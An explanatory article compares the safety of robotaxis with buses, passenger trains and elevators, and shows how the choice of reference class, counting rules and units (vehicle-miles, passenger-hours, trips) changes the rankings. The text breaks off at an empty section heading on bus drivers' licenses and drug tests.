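# Buses, Passenger Trains and Elevators as Safety Benchmarks for Self-Driving Vehicles

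## Why other forms of transport are proposed as benchmarks

Self-driving vehicles carry paying passengers in several American and Chinese cities, and developers, regulators and transport advocates disagree about how safe these vehicles should be. People in this debate often use the word "safer" without specifying a comparison. Most people compare self-driving vehicles with the average human driver. Some researchers and advocates prefer a stricter comparison with buses, passenger trains and elevators, which trained professionals or machines already operate.

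An automated driving system is a combination of sensors, computers and software that does all the driving within set conditions, such as one part of a city, without needing a human driver to take over. SAE International, the engineering association whose definitions the industry uses, also includes systems that may need a person to resume driving. Waymo (2020), the Alphabet subsidiary that dominates the American market, chose to build only systems that never need this. A robotaxi is a passenger car that an automated driving system drives and that people hire by the trip. According to *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), an article in the *Southern California Law Review*, the leading company was providing more than 400,000 robotaxi trips a week by early 2026.

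A benchmark is a measured safety rate used to judge another system's rate. A reference class is the group of cases that someone treats as similar enough to supply the benchmark. In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (2026) compares Waymo's record with that of American drivers, who travel around 80 million miles for every death. That rate is the benchmark, and American drivers are the reference class. Most of the dispute is about the reference class, because the choice of class largely determines whether a system is judged safe.

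### The average driver, and the objection to it

The case for the human benchmark is practical, because people already drive and kill many people doing it, so a machine that crashes less looks like an improvement. In July 2026 researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, reported that Waymo's vehicles had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers (IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026)). Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of state highway safety offices, responded in GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026) that the standard must be "progress, not perfection", and that the public had expected automated vehicles to be flawless while accepting a human record of more than 36,000 deaths a year.

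Goodall (2021), in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, objects to using the average crash rate as the benchmark because it includes illegal driving. National rates count drunk and distracted drivers, so a vehicle that crashes at the average rate is "somewhere between drunk and sober". He partly accepts that society tolerates some illegal driving, since it requires neither speed governors nor alcohol detectors in new cars. But police still enforce the laws against speeding and drunk driving, and he thinks it would be irresponsible to introduce a machine with the crash rate of an occasional lawbreaker.

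The objection is stronger because of how robotaxi fleets work. The human average combines a careful majority of drivers with a dangerous minority, whom courts can take off the road individually. A fleet that matches this average has no careful majority, because every vehicle runs much the same software. In a sense, according to *Regulating Robotaxis*, all of one company's robotaxis have the same driver.

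Goodall also estimated the size of the difference. He could not do this from police records because nobody logs the miles that people drive while distracted without crashing. He instead used the largest naturalistic driving study, a type of study that records people's ordinary driving. It was part of the second Strategic Highway Research Program and used cameras and motion sensors to follow more than 3,500 American drivers for three years and 30 million miles. Analysts checked the crashes and 19,732 short samples of uneventful driving for signs of error or impairment.

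What Goodall calls model driving is sober, rested, attentive and cautious. It accounted for 12.3% of 905 crashes. Its share of ordinary driving, call it *b*, he had to work out backward from a factor with a known effect. Distraction figured in 68.3% of the crashes and 51.93% of the uneventful samples, and it doubles the risk of a crash relative to model driving. So:

(0.683 / 0.5193) ÷ (0.123 / *b*) = 2, which gives *b* ≈ 0.187

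Model driving thus made up 18.7% of the driving but only 12.3% of the crashes, so the crash rate for all driving was about 1.5 times the rate for model driving (0.187 / 0.123). The study's overall rate was 20.2 crashes per million vehicle-miles (a vehicle-mile is one mile traveled by one vehicle, however many people are in it). Dividing by 1.5 gives a rate of about 13.5 for model driving, which is 33% lower. Goodall argues that an automated vehicle designed only to drive as the law requires should do at least that well.

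The breakdown does not quite fit the phrase about drunk and sober, because taking out drunk driving alone lowers the crash rate by only about half of one percent, and taking out tired driving lowers it hardly more. Nearly all of the improvement comes from attention. But the study counted every bump, including low-speed contacts that did no damage, and its crash rate is roughly ten times the rate of crashes that police record. We cannot tell from it how much drink and fatigue contribute to deaths, and their share of those could be much larger. People can also do better than model driving, since drivers with a child in the rear seat crashed at half the model rate.

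### What buses, trains and elevators add

A model driver is still a private motorist in a private car, whereas a robotaxi passenger takes no part in the driving. Robotaxi passengers are in this respect like customers of the carriages, steamboats, streetcars, buses and trains that *Regulating Robotaxis* lists as older services "in which the user is not the operator". These services are another possible reference class, in which companies and public agencies are responsible for the safety of people who have handed over control.

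Bus drivers hold special licenses, and inspectors check buses more regularly than private cars. Buses also share city streets with pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers, so their safety record gives some idea of what professional human operation can achieve on the roads that robotaxis use.

Passenger trains offer a safety benchmark for transport in which engineers control the route as well as the vehicle. They run on track that keeps most other traffic away, and signals govern when each train may move. Some have no driver. Driverless lines opened in Kobe, Japan, in 1981 and in Lille, France, in 1983, and the automated people mover in Morgantown, West Virginia, has run for more than fifty years.

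Elevators have carried the public without operators for decades, though they seem an odd benchmark beside buses and trains because few people think of them as transport. Operatorless models appeared in private houses in the 1890s, according to Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*.

### Three purposes for one comparison

People compare self-driving vehicles with buses, passenger trains and elevators for different purposes, and evidence that serves one purpose can be nearly useless for another.

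Goodall, of the Virginia Transportation Research Council, wants a target that a regulator might set. American law obliges the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to order manufacturers to remedy defects that pose an "unreasonable risk", but when he wrote, no state or federal rule set a maximum crash rate for automated vehicles. A known benchmark could help define "unreasonable". Commentators had proposed that the vehicles be anywhere from 2 to 100 times safer than people, and it is hard to see how to choose among these figures. A rate taken from buses is at least one that an existing service has achieved and the public has accepted. Goodall judged buses the best match of all the modes he compared.

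Transit advocates ask where public money would save the most lives. In *Safer Than You Think!* (2023), Todd Litman, who directs the Victoria Transport Policy Institute in Canada, puts the rate of death and injury per mile on public transit at about a tenth of the rate in cars, and argues that traffic-safety programs should include transit investment. Scientific American's *These Charts Explain Why Public Transit Is Safer Than Driving* uses National Safety Council figures, which count only deaths, and finds a wider gap. Per passenger-mile, the death rate in cars is more than 50 times that of buses and 17 times that of passenger trains. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* cites Litman in response to the IIHS results and calls for investment in transit. David Zipper, a senior fellow at the MIT Mobility Initiative, considers bus and rail service, speed limiters,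 protected bike lanes and traffic cameras all better proven than robotaxis, and he expects many of them to be far cheaper.

A crash rate per mile is not enough for this purpose, because the number of miles may change. Zipper supposes that automated vehicles are 20% safer than human drivers and increase total driving by 30%. Crashes would then rise by 4%, since 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04. Such an increase in driving is plausible, as Litman (2026), in *Autonomous Vehicle Implementation Predictions*, expects vehicle travel and sprawl to grow by 10 to 30% under current policies. The effect on safety also depends on how passengers would otherwise have travelled. A robotaxi that takes a passenger off a bus probably adds risk, while one that carries someone who would otherwise have driven drunk removes a good deal of it, even though the robotaxi's own crash rate is the same in both cases. An essay by a public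 transport employee, *Are Self-Driving Cars Safer than Public Transit?*, tries to account for some of this in San Francisco by estimating how many injuries Waymo and the BART rail system each prevent, assuming for simplicity that all their passengers would otherwise have gone by car.

Litman's evidence that transit makes whole cities safer is weaker than his evidence that it is safe to ride. Across 101 American cities, those where residents average more than 50 transit trips a year have about half the traffic death rate of those where they average fewer than 20. He suggests that the compact, walkable places that support transit are safer anyway, and that good service gives teenagers, drinkers and other risky drivers an alternative to driving. Only the second is clearly an effect of transit, and ridership statistically accounts for about a quarter of the variation in death rates between cities.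 Zipper does not estimate the cost per death averted for robotaxis or for the alternatives, which would eventually be necessary to support a claim about the best use of money.

Elevators are cited mainly as evidence that people can safely trust a machine without a driver. *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism* (Henn, 2015) tells the familiar story, drawing on the elevator historian Lee Gray. A driverless elevator existed by 1900, but riders walked in, looked around for the operator and walked out. In 1945 a strike by New York's elevator operators kept one and a half million office workers from their jobs, and building owners demanded a change. The industry tried to win riders over with a recorded voice, a telephone, a large red stop button, and advertisements showing children and grandmothers pressing the buttons. Henn reported that Google's designers were studying the episode,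 hoping to avoid a similar fifty-year wait. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, later listed elevators and driverless metros as precedents in *Examples of Automation That Raised Eyebrows Before Becoming Mainstream*.

The history is less reliable than its popularity suggests. In *The 25-Year Elevator Gap*, Miller (2026) admits that he had told the story himself before he looked into it and found it "not quite true". He counts twenty-five years between the first elevator that could run itself and the first office tower that relied on one, and he credits four ordinary forces, not the strike, with ending the delay. Histories in the trade magazine Elevator World are consistent with at least part of this correction. The early operatorless machines suited private houses and small apartment buildings, and the modern kind arrived only in the early 1950s (*1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design*).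 Serving an office tower during the morning rush is much harder than serving a private house, so some of the delay may have had little to do with fear.

Public acceptance does not measure safety. Before elevator manufacturers removed the operator, they had added doors with safety bumpers and automatic stopping. These features protected riders from falls like those Gray describes, in which people jumped for a departing car and landed half inside it. The soothing voice only made riders calmer. A robotaxi company that added such a voice but neglected safety features would gain public trust without making its vehicles safer.

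### Five points of resemblance

Whatever its purpose, the comparison is valid only to the extent that the other form of transport resembles a robotaxi. The two may be similar or different in five respects: the operator, the vehicle, the surroundings, the people at risk, and inspection and oversight.

Buses share the streets with robotaxis, but a person drives them. Driverless metros and elevators, like robotaxis, have no person at the controls, but they run on track or in shafts that keep nearly everyone else out. Their controllers also have far less to decide. An elevator must stop at the right floor and hold the door for anyone standing in it, whereas an automated driving system must predict what a child on a scooter will do. Automated driving systems can also fail in ways that people seldom do. Zipper mentions self-driving cars that drove into flood water, and Waymo vehicles that froze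 at intersections when a power outage darkened San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025. Goodall points out that human drivers would still run into a vehicle whose system was faultless.

The type of vehicle affects who gets hurt. Goodall found that bus passengers face much less risk than people in cars, but that buses are no safer than cars for people outside the vehicle. He warns against any standard that hides this kind of trade-off. Automated vehicles that killed 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians might be unacceptable, even though they saved 900 lives overall. Robotaxis raise the same problem because they drive many miles with no passenger aboard, when they cannot injure an occupant but can still hit a cyclist. Counting only occupant injuries would therefore make them look safer than they are. Elevators endanger few people other than those who ride or repair them.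 Some automated vehicles may need their own benchmark, and Goodall's example is the low-speed shuttle, which does the same job as a bus but weighs much less.

Goodall likens automated vehicles to buses in how they are inspected and overseen, but the likeness is only partial. American vehicle manufacturers certify their own compliance with federal safety standards, and by Waymo's 2020 account, the company itself decides when its vehicles are ready to run without a human operator. Federal and state authorities do, however, require crash reports from robotaxi companies that they do not require from ordinary motorists. Software is a larger difference, because a robotaxi company can change the driving software in every vehicle with a single update, while a bus agency replaces its drivers one at a time. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Zipper that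 companies should "reset the odometer" on their safety data after each major update. If companies did this strictly, any one version of the software could fall well short of the roughly 2 billion miles that Koopman thinks a clear comparison with human drivers would take.

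## How a safety rate is built, and how its unit changes the ranking

A safety rate is the number of casualties divided by exposure, the amount of travel that produced them. In the standard American example, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Quick Facts 2024* divides 39,254 road deaths by 3,294 billion vehicle-miles to get 1.19 deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles. The rate depends on what counts as a road death. The National Safety Council uses the same mileage but somewhat different criteria, and its rate for the year is 1.30.

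Comparing the safety of different forms of transport requires deciding whether to count crashes, injuries or deaths, whether to include people outside the vehicle, and whether to measure travel in miles, hours or trips. A bus can come out safer or more dangerous than a car depending on those decisions, even when the arithmetic is correct.

### Crashes, injuries and deaths

In 2024 American police recorded about 157 crashes for every road death, and about 62 people were injured for every one who died. Deaths are the hardest of these to miss, and agencies report them more consistently across modes and years. *Comparing the Fatality Risks in United States Transportation Across Modes* (Savage, 2013) counts only deaths for these reasons, as Savage explains in a passage quoted in The Journalist's Resource's *Transportation safety over time*. One drawback he noted is that better-built vehicles let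 more people survive crashes, so some of the fall in deaths may appear as a rise in injuries.

Crash counts miss many crashes. NHTSA has estimated that police never learn of 15% of injury crashes and 24% of damage-only crashes, and that another 9% of injury crashes and 24% of damage-only crashes have police reports that never reach a database. Goodall, who cites these figures, points out that they come from telephone surveys, and people forget minor bumps.

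Crashes happen often enough to measure. A vehicle that crashes at a rate of *r* per mile has an e^(−*rn*) chance of covering *n* miles without a crash. That chance falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*r*, so a developer whose vehicles cover that distance without a crash can be 95% confident that the vehicles' crash rate is no higher than *r*. At Goodall's rate for model driving, 13.47 crashes per million miles, the distance is 222,400 miles. For fatal crashes, he cites an estimate by Kalra and Paddock that 100 vehicles would have to drive day and night for 12.5 years to show with the same confidence that they match the national average. He therefore advises developers and regulators to begin with crashes.

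Even across a whole country, passenger trains can have so few deaths that one bad accident would noticeably change the death rate for a decade. Savage counted 70 passenger deaths on American commuter and Amtrak trains from 2000 to 2009, 40 of them in 2005 and 2008.

### Miles, hours and trips

A car that carries two people for one mile adds one vehicle-mile and two passenger-miles. Analysts convert vehicle-miles to passenger-miles by multiplying them by the average number of people aboard. *Driving is safer than light rail*, from the Minnesota think tank American Experiment, divides 7.1 deaths per billion vehicle-miles on urban roads in 2015 by an assumed 1.67 people per vehicle to get 4.3 deaths per billion passenger-miles.

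Vehicle-miles are the right unit for measuring how often a vehicle crashes or hits a pedestrian, since a full bus is no more likely to run someone over than an empty one. To measure a rider's risk, passenger-miles work better. If one of the forty people on a bus dies, dividing by the miles all forty traveled gives each rider's chance of dying per mile.

Both units measure distance, which puts slow vehicles at a disadvantage. A city bus may spend an hour among traffic and pedestrians and cover only eleven miles. Some analysts therefore divide by vehicle-hours, the time that vehicles spend traveling, or by passenger-hours, the time that people spend in them. The conversion needs only an average speed:

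deaths per hour = deaths per mile × miles per hour

Switching from a rate per mile to a rate per hour reverses the ranking of a slow mode and a fast one whenever the slow mode has the higher rate per mile, but by a smaller factor than the ratio of their speeds.

Counting deaths per trip makes an even larger difference. Savage's figures for 2000 to 2009 include 474 deaths of airline passengers, over about 7 billion boardings and 7,290 billion passenger-miles. Per passenger-mile, flying was safer than riding a bus, with 0.07 deaths per billion against 0.11. Per trip, it was far more dangerous, with about 67 deaths per billion boardings. The average American transit trip in 2023 was about five miles long, based on totals in METRO Magazine, and at Savage's bus rate a billion trips of that length would result in about half a death. Most of the danger in flying comes at takeoff and landing, and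 a long flight spreads it over a thousand miles.

Deaths per resident are a fourth kind of rate, common in public health. NHTSA's figure for 2024 is 11.54 road deaths per 100,000 people. This equals the death rate per mile multiplied by the miles driven per resident, about 9,700. Litman prefers this unit because, unlike a rate per mile, it falls when people drive less.

Official statistics use different units for different modes of transport. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Fatality Rates by Mode* divides deaths in cars by vehicle-miles, deaths of pedestrians and cyclists by population, and deaths on airliners by flight hours. Ranking these modes requires converting their rates to a common unit first.

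### Cars, buses and trains in Goodall's comparison

Goodall took American counts of crashes, injuries, deaths and mileage for 2008 to 2017, mostly from the Bureau of Transportation Statistics. He took average speeds and car occupancy largely from the National Household Travel Survey, and bus occupancy from federal highway statistics. Where he lacked passenger-miles, he multiplied vehicle-miles by occupancy. He then divided crashes by vehicle-miles and vehicle-hours, and occupant injuries and deaths by passenger-miles and passenger-hours.

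| Rate per 100 million | Cars | Buses | Passenger rail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crashes, vehicle-miles | 214 | 408 | – |
| Police-reported crashes, vehicle-hours | 5,946 | 4,655 | – |
| Occupant injuries, passenger-miles | 29.9 | 5.1 | 6.7 |
| Occupant injuries, passenger-hours | 832 | 58 | 155 |
| Occupant deaths, passenger-miles | 0.28 | 0.015 | 0.034 |
| Occupant deaths, passenger-hours | 7.9 | 0.18 | 0.8 |

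The average speeds were 27.8 mph for cars and 11.4 mph for buses, so the hourly death rates follow from the rates per mile:

Cars: 0.28 × 27.8 ≈ 7.8

Buses: 0.015 × 11.4 ≈ 0.17

Goodall's own results are 7.9 and 0.18, presumably because he rounded the rates per mile only after converting them.

Car occupants died at about 19 times the rate of bus occupants per mile and about 44 times the rate per hour. No plausible error in the speeds could reverse this, since buses would have to average around 500 mph for their occupants to die as often per hour as car occupants. The gap in injuries is much narrower, about 6 times per mile and 14 times per hour, so the ratio for deaths overstates the general safety advantage of buses.

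The result for crashes is different: buses had nearly twice as many per vehicle-mile as cars (408 against 214) but 22% fewer per vehicle-hour. Goodall suggests that low speeds may explain the high rate per mile, and adds that buses work in dense urban areas, where crashes are more common. The reversal depends on the estimated average bus speed of 11.4 mph. If buses averaged more than about 14.6 mph, they would also crash more often than cars per hour. The household survey mostly captures trips people remember making, and if the national crash counts include school buses and intercity coaches, the fleet's true average speed could well be above 14.6 mph.

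Rail passengers died at about an eighth of the rate of car occupants per mile and about a tenth per hour, but at more than twice the rate of bus occupants by either unit. Goodall gives no rate for people hit by trains, so his rail figures cover only passengers, the safest part of a railroad's record. Changing the unit does reorder other modes in his data. Airliners had fewer occupant deaths than buses per 100 million passenger-miles (0.001 against 0.015) but more per 100 million passenger-hours (0.52 against 0.18). Walking was deadlier than cycling per mile but less deadly per hour.

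In Goodall's main table, the note numbers are off by one from the pedestrian row onward. The number on the passenger rail row leads to the elevator note, which dates the data to 1997–2010 and bases speed on a climb of 45 feet in 20 seconds, or about 1.5 mph. Dividing the hourly rail rates by the rates per mile gives a train speed of about 23 mph. The correct note for rail is the preceding one, which refers to the transit industry's annual fact book.

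His death rate for car occupants also looks low. Savage's rate, which covers an earlier decade and includes light trucks, is 0.73 per 100 million passenger-miles, and USAFacts' *Is flying safer than driving?* gives 0.53 for cars and trucks in 2023. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics reports 0.8 deaths of car and light-truck occupants per 100 million vehicle-miles for 2010 to 2014, the middle of Goodall's period. With 1.6 people in each vehicle, that is about 0.5 per 100 million passenger-miles. Goodall does not discuss the difference. One possible cause is the division of mileage between cars and light trucks, which NHTSA revises before it calculates its own rates. If 0.5 is closer to the true rate, buses were about 33 times safer than cars for their occupants, not 19 times. Savage's data make it 67 times, and the figures in Scientific American more than 50. Buses are clearly safer,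 but how much safer varies more than threefold with the choice of data.

### People outside the vehicle

Goodall calculated separate rates for people outside the vehicle (pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles). Buses killed 1.6 of them per 100 million vehicle-miles, twice the 0.8 killed by cars. Per 100 million vehicle-hours, buses killed fewer, at 17.8 compared with 20.9 for cars. The ranking for injuries also reverses, with buses injuring 70 people and cars 36 per 100 million vehicle-miles, but 803 and 1,013 per 100 million vehicle-hours. These hourly results are as fragile as the one for crashes, since buses would lose their small advantage in deaths if they averaged about 13.4 mph.

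Neither unit allows for how many people the vehicle carries. A bus that kills twice as many outsiders per mile as a car kills the same number per passenger-mile if it carries twice as many people, which is only three or four. Transit buses need more riders than that, because they stay in cities and have a higher death rate than buses in general. In a presentation in *FTA Safety Workshop*, Edwards and Glendon (2026) give the Federal Transit Administration's figure for fiscal 2025 as 3.85 deaths of all kinds per 100 million miles in service. So a nearly empty city bus may be more dangerous overall than the cars that could replace it, even though the few people aboard are very safe.

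The debate over whether transit is safer than driving is largely about whether to count these outsiders. Savage counted passengers and the drivers of private vehicles. Randal O'Toole, an economist who favors replacing light rail with buses, counted everyone killed. Reason Foundation's *Is Riding the Train Safer Than Driving?* reproduces his figures, which combine road data for 2003 with transit data from 1990 to 2001. Wendell Cox's consultancy made a similar calculation for 1994 in The Public Purpose's *US Land Passenger Transport Safety*. All three results appear below as deaths per billion passenger-miles.

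| | Savage, people aboard only | Reason Foundation, all victims | The Public Purpose, all victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | 7.28 (cars and light trucks, all roads) | 3.4 to 6.9 (urban roads) | 7.0 (urban roads) |
| Buses | 0.11 | 4.3 | 6.0 |
| Subways | 0.24 (with light rail) | 3.1 | 10.8 (all urban rail) |
| Light rail | – | 11.6 | – |
| Commuter rail | 0.43 (with Amtrak) | 7.7 | – |

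Counting everyone killed, not only occupants, multiplies the bus rate by about 40 on O'Toole's figures and more than 50 on Cox's, while the rate for road traffic hardly rises. A rate for car occupants already includes most of the harm that cars do to each other, because anyone killed when two cars collide is a car occupant. But when a bus hits a car, the person who dies is usually in the car, so a rate for bus passengers leaves that death out. A comparison limited to occupants therefore omits far more of the harm from buses and trains than from cars.

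Savage's car rate also covers rural roads, where the risk of death in 2009 was 2.7 times that on urban roads. O'Toole and Cox used urban roads, which is fairer to cars because transit runs mostly in cities. O'Toole's rate is 3.4 for urban interstates, which have no pedestrians, and 6.9 for ordinary streets. Buses mostly use ordinary streets, and at 4.3 they were safer than the traffic around them, even with every victim counted.

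O'Toole later put light rail's rate at 12.5 deaths per billion passenger-miles, against 4.9 for cars. Litman (2015), in *How Not to Evaluate Public Transit Risks*, replied that most of the victims are pedestrians and that light rail runs only in dense city centers, where cars and buses might do no better. This is a fair objection to the comparison, but it does not show that light rail is safe. Litman also maintains that transit has less than half the death rate of cars when people outside the vehicle are included, but the chart behind this claim has no bar for light rail.

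For 2011 to 2019, O'Toole divided about 275 transit deaths a year by 55 billion passenger-miles and got 5.0 deaths per billion. For urban roads, he divided 17,500 deaths by 3.6 trillion passenger-miles and got 4.9. A difference that small depends entirely on the counting rules. He includes suicides, arguing that a transit agency can put up platform walls. The Federal Transit Administration attributes half of recent transit deaths to trespass and suicide, and without them transit's death rate would probably have been well below that of urban roads.

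Analysts also differ in whether they count staff deaths, a difference that gets little notice. About 40 people a year died aboard American buses in Savage's decade, a quarter of them drivers or other employees. Including them raises his bus rate from 0.11 to about 0.14 deaths per billion passenger-miles, close to the 0.15 that Goodall found for all occupants.

Savage measured the risk to staff separately, as deaths per 1,000 employees in 2009. Taxi and limousine workers had by far the highest rate in passenger transport, 0.62, compared with 0.10 in urban transit and 0.06 on railroads. Assaults and other violent acts caused 55% of these workers' deaths. Driverless taxis would spare drivers these risks, but a rate that counts only passenger deaths omits that benefit.

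### Double counting and mixed units

A driver who dies when a train hits a car at a crossing is both a road death and a railroad death. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Distribution of Transportation Fatalities by Mode* leaves such deaths out of the railroad count when it adds up the national total, and it leaves out deaths involving transit buses because the highway count already includes them. The separate counts for each mode still overlap. The overlap is a trivial share of road deaths but a large share of railroad deaths. In the decade Savage studied, about 350 of the 876 people who died each year on mainline railroads died at crossings.

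Counting a collision between a train and a car in both modes' rates is correct for measuring how many deaths involve each mode, but it is a mistake when adding the two figures or calculating each mode's share of all deaths.

Federal statisticians also warn that the railroad and transit counts include deaths from falls in stations and from a fire in a work shed, whereas the highway count leaves out deaths in automobile repair shops. This makes transit and railroads look more dangerous relative to cars than they are.

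The American Public Transportation Association (APTA), the industry's lobby, has published figures with several of these problems. *Public Transit Safety* (APTA, 2025) presents transit as the safest form of surface transport because it accounted for only 540 of 39,885 highway and transit deaths in 2024, or 1.4%. That share does not adjust for how far people travel by each mode. Transit carried 35 billion passenger-miles in 2023 according to METRO Magazine, or 39.7 billion according to a more recent figure in APTA's fact book (2025), so the 540 deaths work out to about 14 or 15 per billion passenger-miles. The other 39,345 deaths work out to about 7.5 per billion, using 2024 road mileage and 1.6 people per vehicle. By this measure transit had about twice the death rate of the roads, though trespass and suicide account for much of transit's rate. The association's other claim, that transit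 is ten times safer for passengers than traveling by car, can also be true because it concerns only the people on board.

Macfarlane (2020), in *Transit Safety*, tried to rebuild an earlier chart from the association using official data, but could not get so large an advantage for transit. He suspects that its compilers divided road deaths by vehicle-miles and transit deaths by passenger-miles, and that they counted everyone killed on the roads but only passengers on transit. In 2023, there were 1.26 road deaths of all kinds per 100 million vehicle-miles, and 0.53 deaths of car and truck occupants per 100 million passenger-miles. Together, the two suspected errors would make driving look 2.4 times as dangerous to vehicle occupants as it was.

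Critics of transit have mixed their units as well. In FEE's *How Public Transit Undermines Safety* (2006), John Semmens called trains extraordinarily dangerous to be near because light rail killed 359 people per billion vehicle-miles, 33 times his figure of 11 for urban cars. But he also gave light rail's rate as 14 deaths per billion passenger-miles, which implies that each light-rail vehicle carried about 26 people, as many as 16 cars would carry at 1.6 people per car. At that occupancy, cars killed about 7 people per billion passenger-miles, so light rail was about twice as deadly. Semmens put the cars' rate per passenger-mile at 10, which would require an average of only 1.1 people per car.

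Secondary accounts introduce their own errors. Savage's rate of 0.43 deaths per billion passenger-miles on mainline trains is 70 passenger deaths divided by 163 billion passenger-miles, so it already excludes people outside the train. The Journalist's Resource subtracted those people again and published a rate of 0.15.

During the pandemic, the death rate per passenger-mile on transit rose mainly because ridership collapsed. Transit deaths in 2020, excluding commuter trains, were only 8.6% higher than in 2019, but O'Toole's rate rose to 15.7 per billion passenger-miles, three times the average for the previous decade. He concluded that transit had become considerably less safe than driving. The Federal Transit Administration instead divides deaths by vehicle-miles in passenger service. Novak (2026), in *Safety Data Trends*, reports 9.45 deaths per 100 million of these miles in fiscal 2020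 and 9.29 in fiscal 2021, both lower than the 10.38 of 2022, when riders were returning. The buses and trains were about as dangerous as before to the people around them, but the deaths were divided by fewer passenger-miles.

For automated vehicles, Goodall recommends vehicle-miles and vehicle-hours over any unit based on people, because a company could improve its rate per passenger-mile by putting more riders in the back seat. He would use the two together, because a fleet can accumulate safe miles on empty freeways and safe hours by idling in a parking lot. He suggests that hours in motion might be a better unit than either.

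## Buses: trained drivers in ordinary traffic

The argument for buses as the best benchmark is that they run on the same streets as robotaxis, with licensed and drug-tested drivers, regular inspections, and an agency or company that is accountable for accidents. By this argument, if these safeguards keep deaths low, a regulator may fairly expect a company that replaces the driver with software to keep them as low.

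All of these premises are partly true, but buses also owe much of their low passenger death rate to their weight, which has nothing to do with the driver, and robotaxis are much lighter.

### City buses, school buses and coaches

The Federal Transit Administration collects the American figures for city buses. For the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, Edwards and Glendon report 109 deaths and 16,228 injuries, or 3.85 deaths and 572.5 injuries per 100 million vehicle-miles in passenger service. These preliminary totals cover passengers, drivers, pedestrians and people in other vehicles, and they include suicides and homicides. They also seem to include dial-a-ride vans, which the agency calls "demand response" and treats elsewhere in the same presentation as a bus service. Collisions with other vehicles accounted for 47 of the deaths, and collisions with a person for 38.

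Passengers account for a small share of bus deaths. According to USAFacts, 37 passengers died on public buses and trains in 2024. Of these, 12 (32%) died on buses, or 0.09 per 100 million passenger-miles. The transit agency was counting about 120 bus deaths of all kinds a year in that period. Some of the 12 may have died for reasons unrelated to driving. The agency recorded 15 deaths from assaults on bus riders in fiscal 2024, although it counts anyone who does not work for the transit system as a rider.

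School buses show the same pattern more strongly. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Traffic Safety Facts 2015-2024 Data* (2026) counts 1,069 deaths over ten years in crashes involving school transport. Only 119 of the dead were inside the school vehicle, 49 of them drivers and 70 passengers. People in other vehicles made up 70% of the total and pedestrians 15%. The National Safety Council's *School Bus* reports 110 deaths in 2024, down from 128 the year before, and 13 of the 110 died in two crashes, in Illinois and Florida. It also estimates that 20.3 million children ride to and from school each day. Over a 180-day school year that is about 7.3 billion rides, so an average of seven passenger deaths a year is roughly one per billion rides.

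Safety data for intercity coaches are harder to isolate. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Table 2-24*, on bus occupant safety, combines them with school and transit buses. European figures combine coaches with city buses. The International Railway Safety Council's *Safety Statistics* gives 0.24 bus occupant deaths per billion passenger-kilometers in the European Union in 2019, compared with 2.52 for cars. The bus figure equals about 0.04 deaths per 100 million passenger-miles.

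| Service and period | People counted | Deaths | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US city buses, fiscal 2025 | Everyone | 109 | 3.85 per 100 million vehicle-miles in service |
| US city buses, 2024 | Passengers | 12 | 0.09 per 100 million passenger-miles |
| US school transport, 2015–2024 | Everyone | 107 a year | – |
| US school transport, 2015–2024 | Passengers | 7 a year | about 1 per billion rides |
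| EU buses and coaches, 2019 | Occupants | – | 0.04 per 100 million passenger-miles |

A national death rate that combines city buses, school buses and coaches mainly describes school buses and coaches, which spend much of their time on suburban roads and highways. Savage's rate of 0.11 passenger deaths per billion passenger-miles came from about 30 passenger deaths a year, which implies that Americans traveled about 270 billion miles a year by bus. The USAFacts figures imply only about 14 billion miles on city buses in 2024.

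This probably explains much of the disagreement about how much safer buses are than cars. The National Academies' *Critical Issues in Transportation for 2024 and Beyond* (2024) quotes a ten-year average in which the death rate in cars and light trucks was more than 20 times that of buses, and Scientific American's ratio was more than 50. But USAFacts reports 0.53 deaths per 100 million passenger-miles for car occupants in 2023, only about six times its 2024 rate for city buses. Six is the more relevant ratio for a city robotaxi, but it is based on 12 deaths, and the ratio could easily have been four or nine in another year.

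### Why one injury rate is ten times another

USAFacts reports 54.3 injuries per 100 million passenger-miles on buses in 2024, while Goodall's rate for 2008 to 2017 was 5.1. A bus is about six times safer than a car by Goodall's figures but more dangerous by those of USAFacts, since car and truck occupants suffered 42.2 injuries per 100 million miles in 2023.

The higher figure comes from transit agencies' reports under federal rules, which count an injury whenever anyone leaves the scene immediately for medical care. The Federal Transit Administration's *2025 NTD Safety & Security Quick Reference Guide* (2025) lists slips, falls, boarding accidents, abrupt maneuvers and badly secured wheelchairs among the qualifying causes. For collisions, the Federal Transit Administration's *2025 Safety and Security Policy Manual* (2025) requires a report if anyone dies or needs transport for medical care,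 if any vehicle needs towing, or if damage reaches $25,000.

Goodall took most of his figures from the Bureau of Transportation Statistics, which draws its bus-occupant injury counts from a sample of police-reported crashes. If a driver brakes hard to avoid a cyclist and a standing passenger falls and breaks a wrist, the transit agency must report the injury, but the police sample will not include it because there was no collision.

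Such injuries are common. Edwards and Glendon (2025), in *FTA Safety Hot Topics*, attribute 41% of about 85,700 bus injuries from October 2018 to September 2024 to collisions with motor vehicles, 3% to collisions with people, and 5% to assaults. The remaining 51% fall under "all others", and the example given is a personal injury on a bus. Leaving these out would only halve the total, but the total includes everyone hurt. Many of the people hurt in collisions were presumably in the other vehicle, so falls and similar accidents probably account for well over half of passenger injuries.

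Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the different mix of buses. City buses stop every few blocks and carry standing passengers, while schoolchildren sit down and coach passengers may travel for hours between stops. Most of the 270 billion passenger-miles are on school buses and coaches, so the injury rate for all buses is much lower than the rate for city passengers alone.

The 54.3 for buses and the 42.2 for cars follow different counting rules, because road statistics leave out people who slip on the curb while getting out of a car. A robotaxi company that wants to compare itself with buses would have to count injuries as transit agencies do. That includes an unbelted passenger who needs an ambulance after the car brakes sharply, even if the car hits nothing.

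### Licenses, drug tests and working hours

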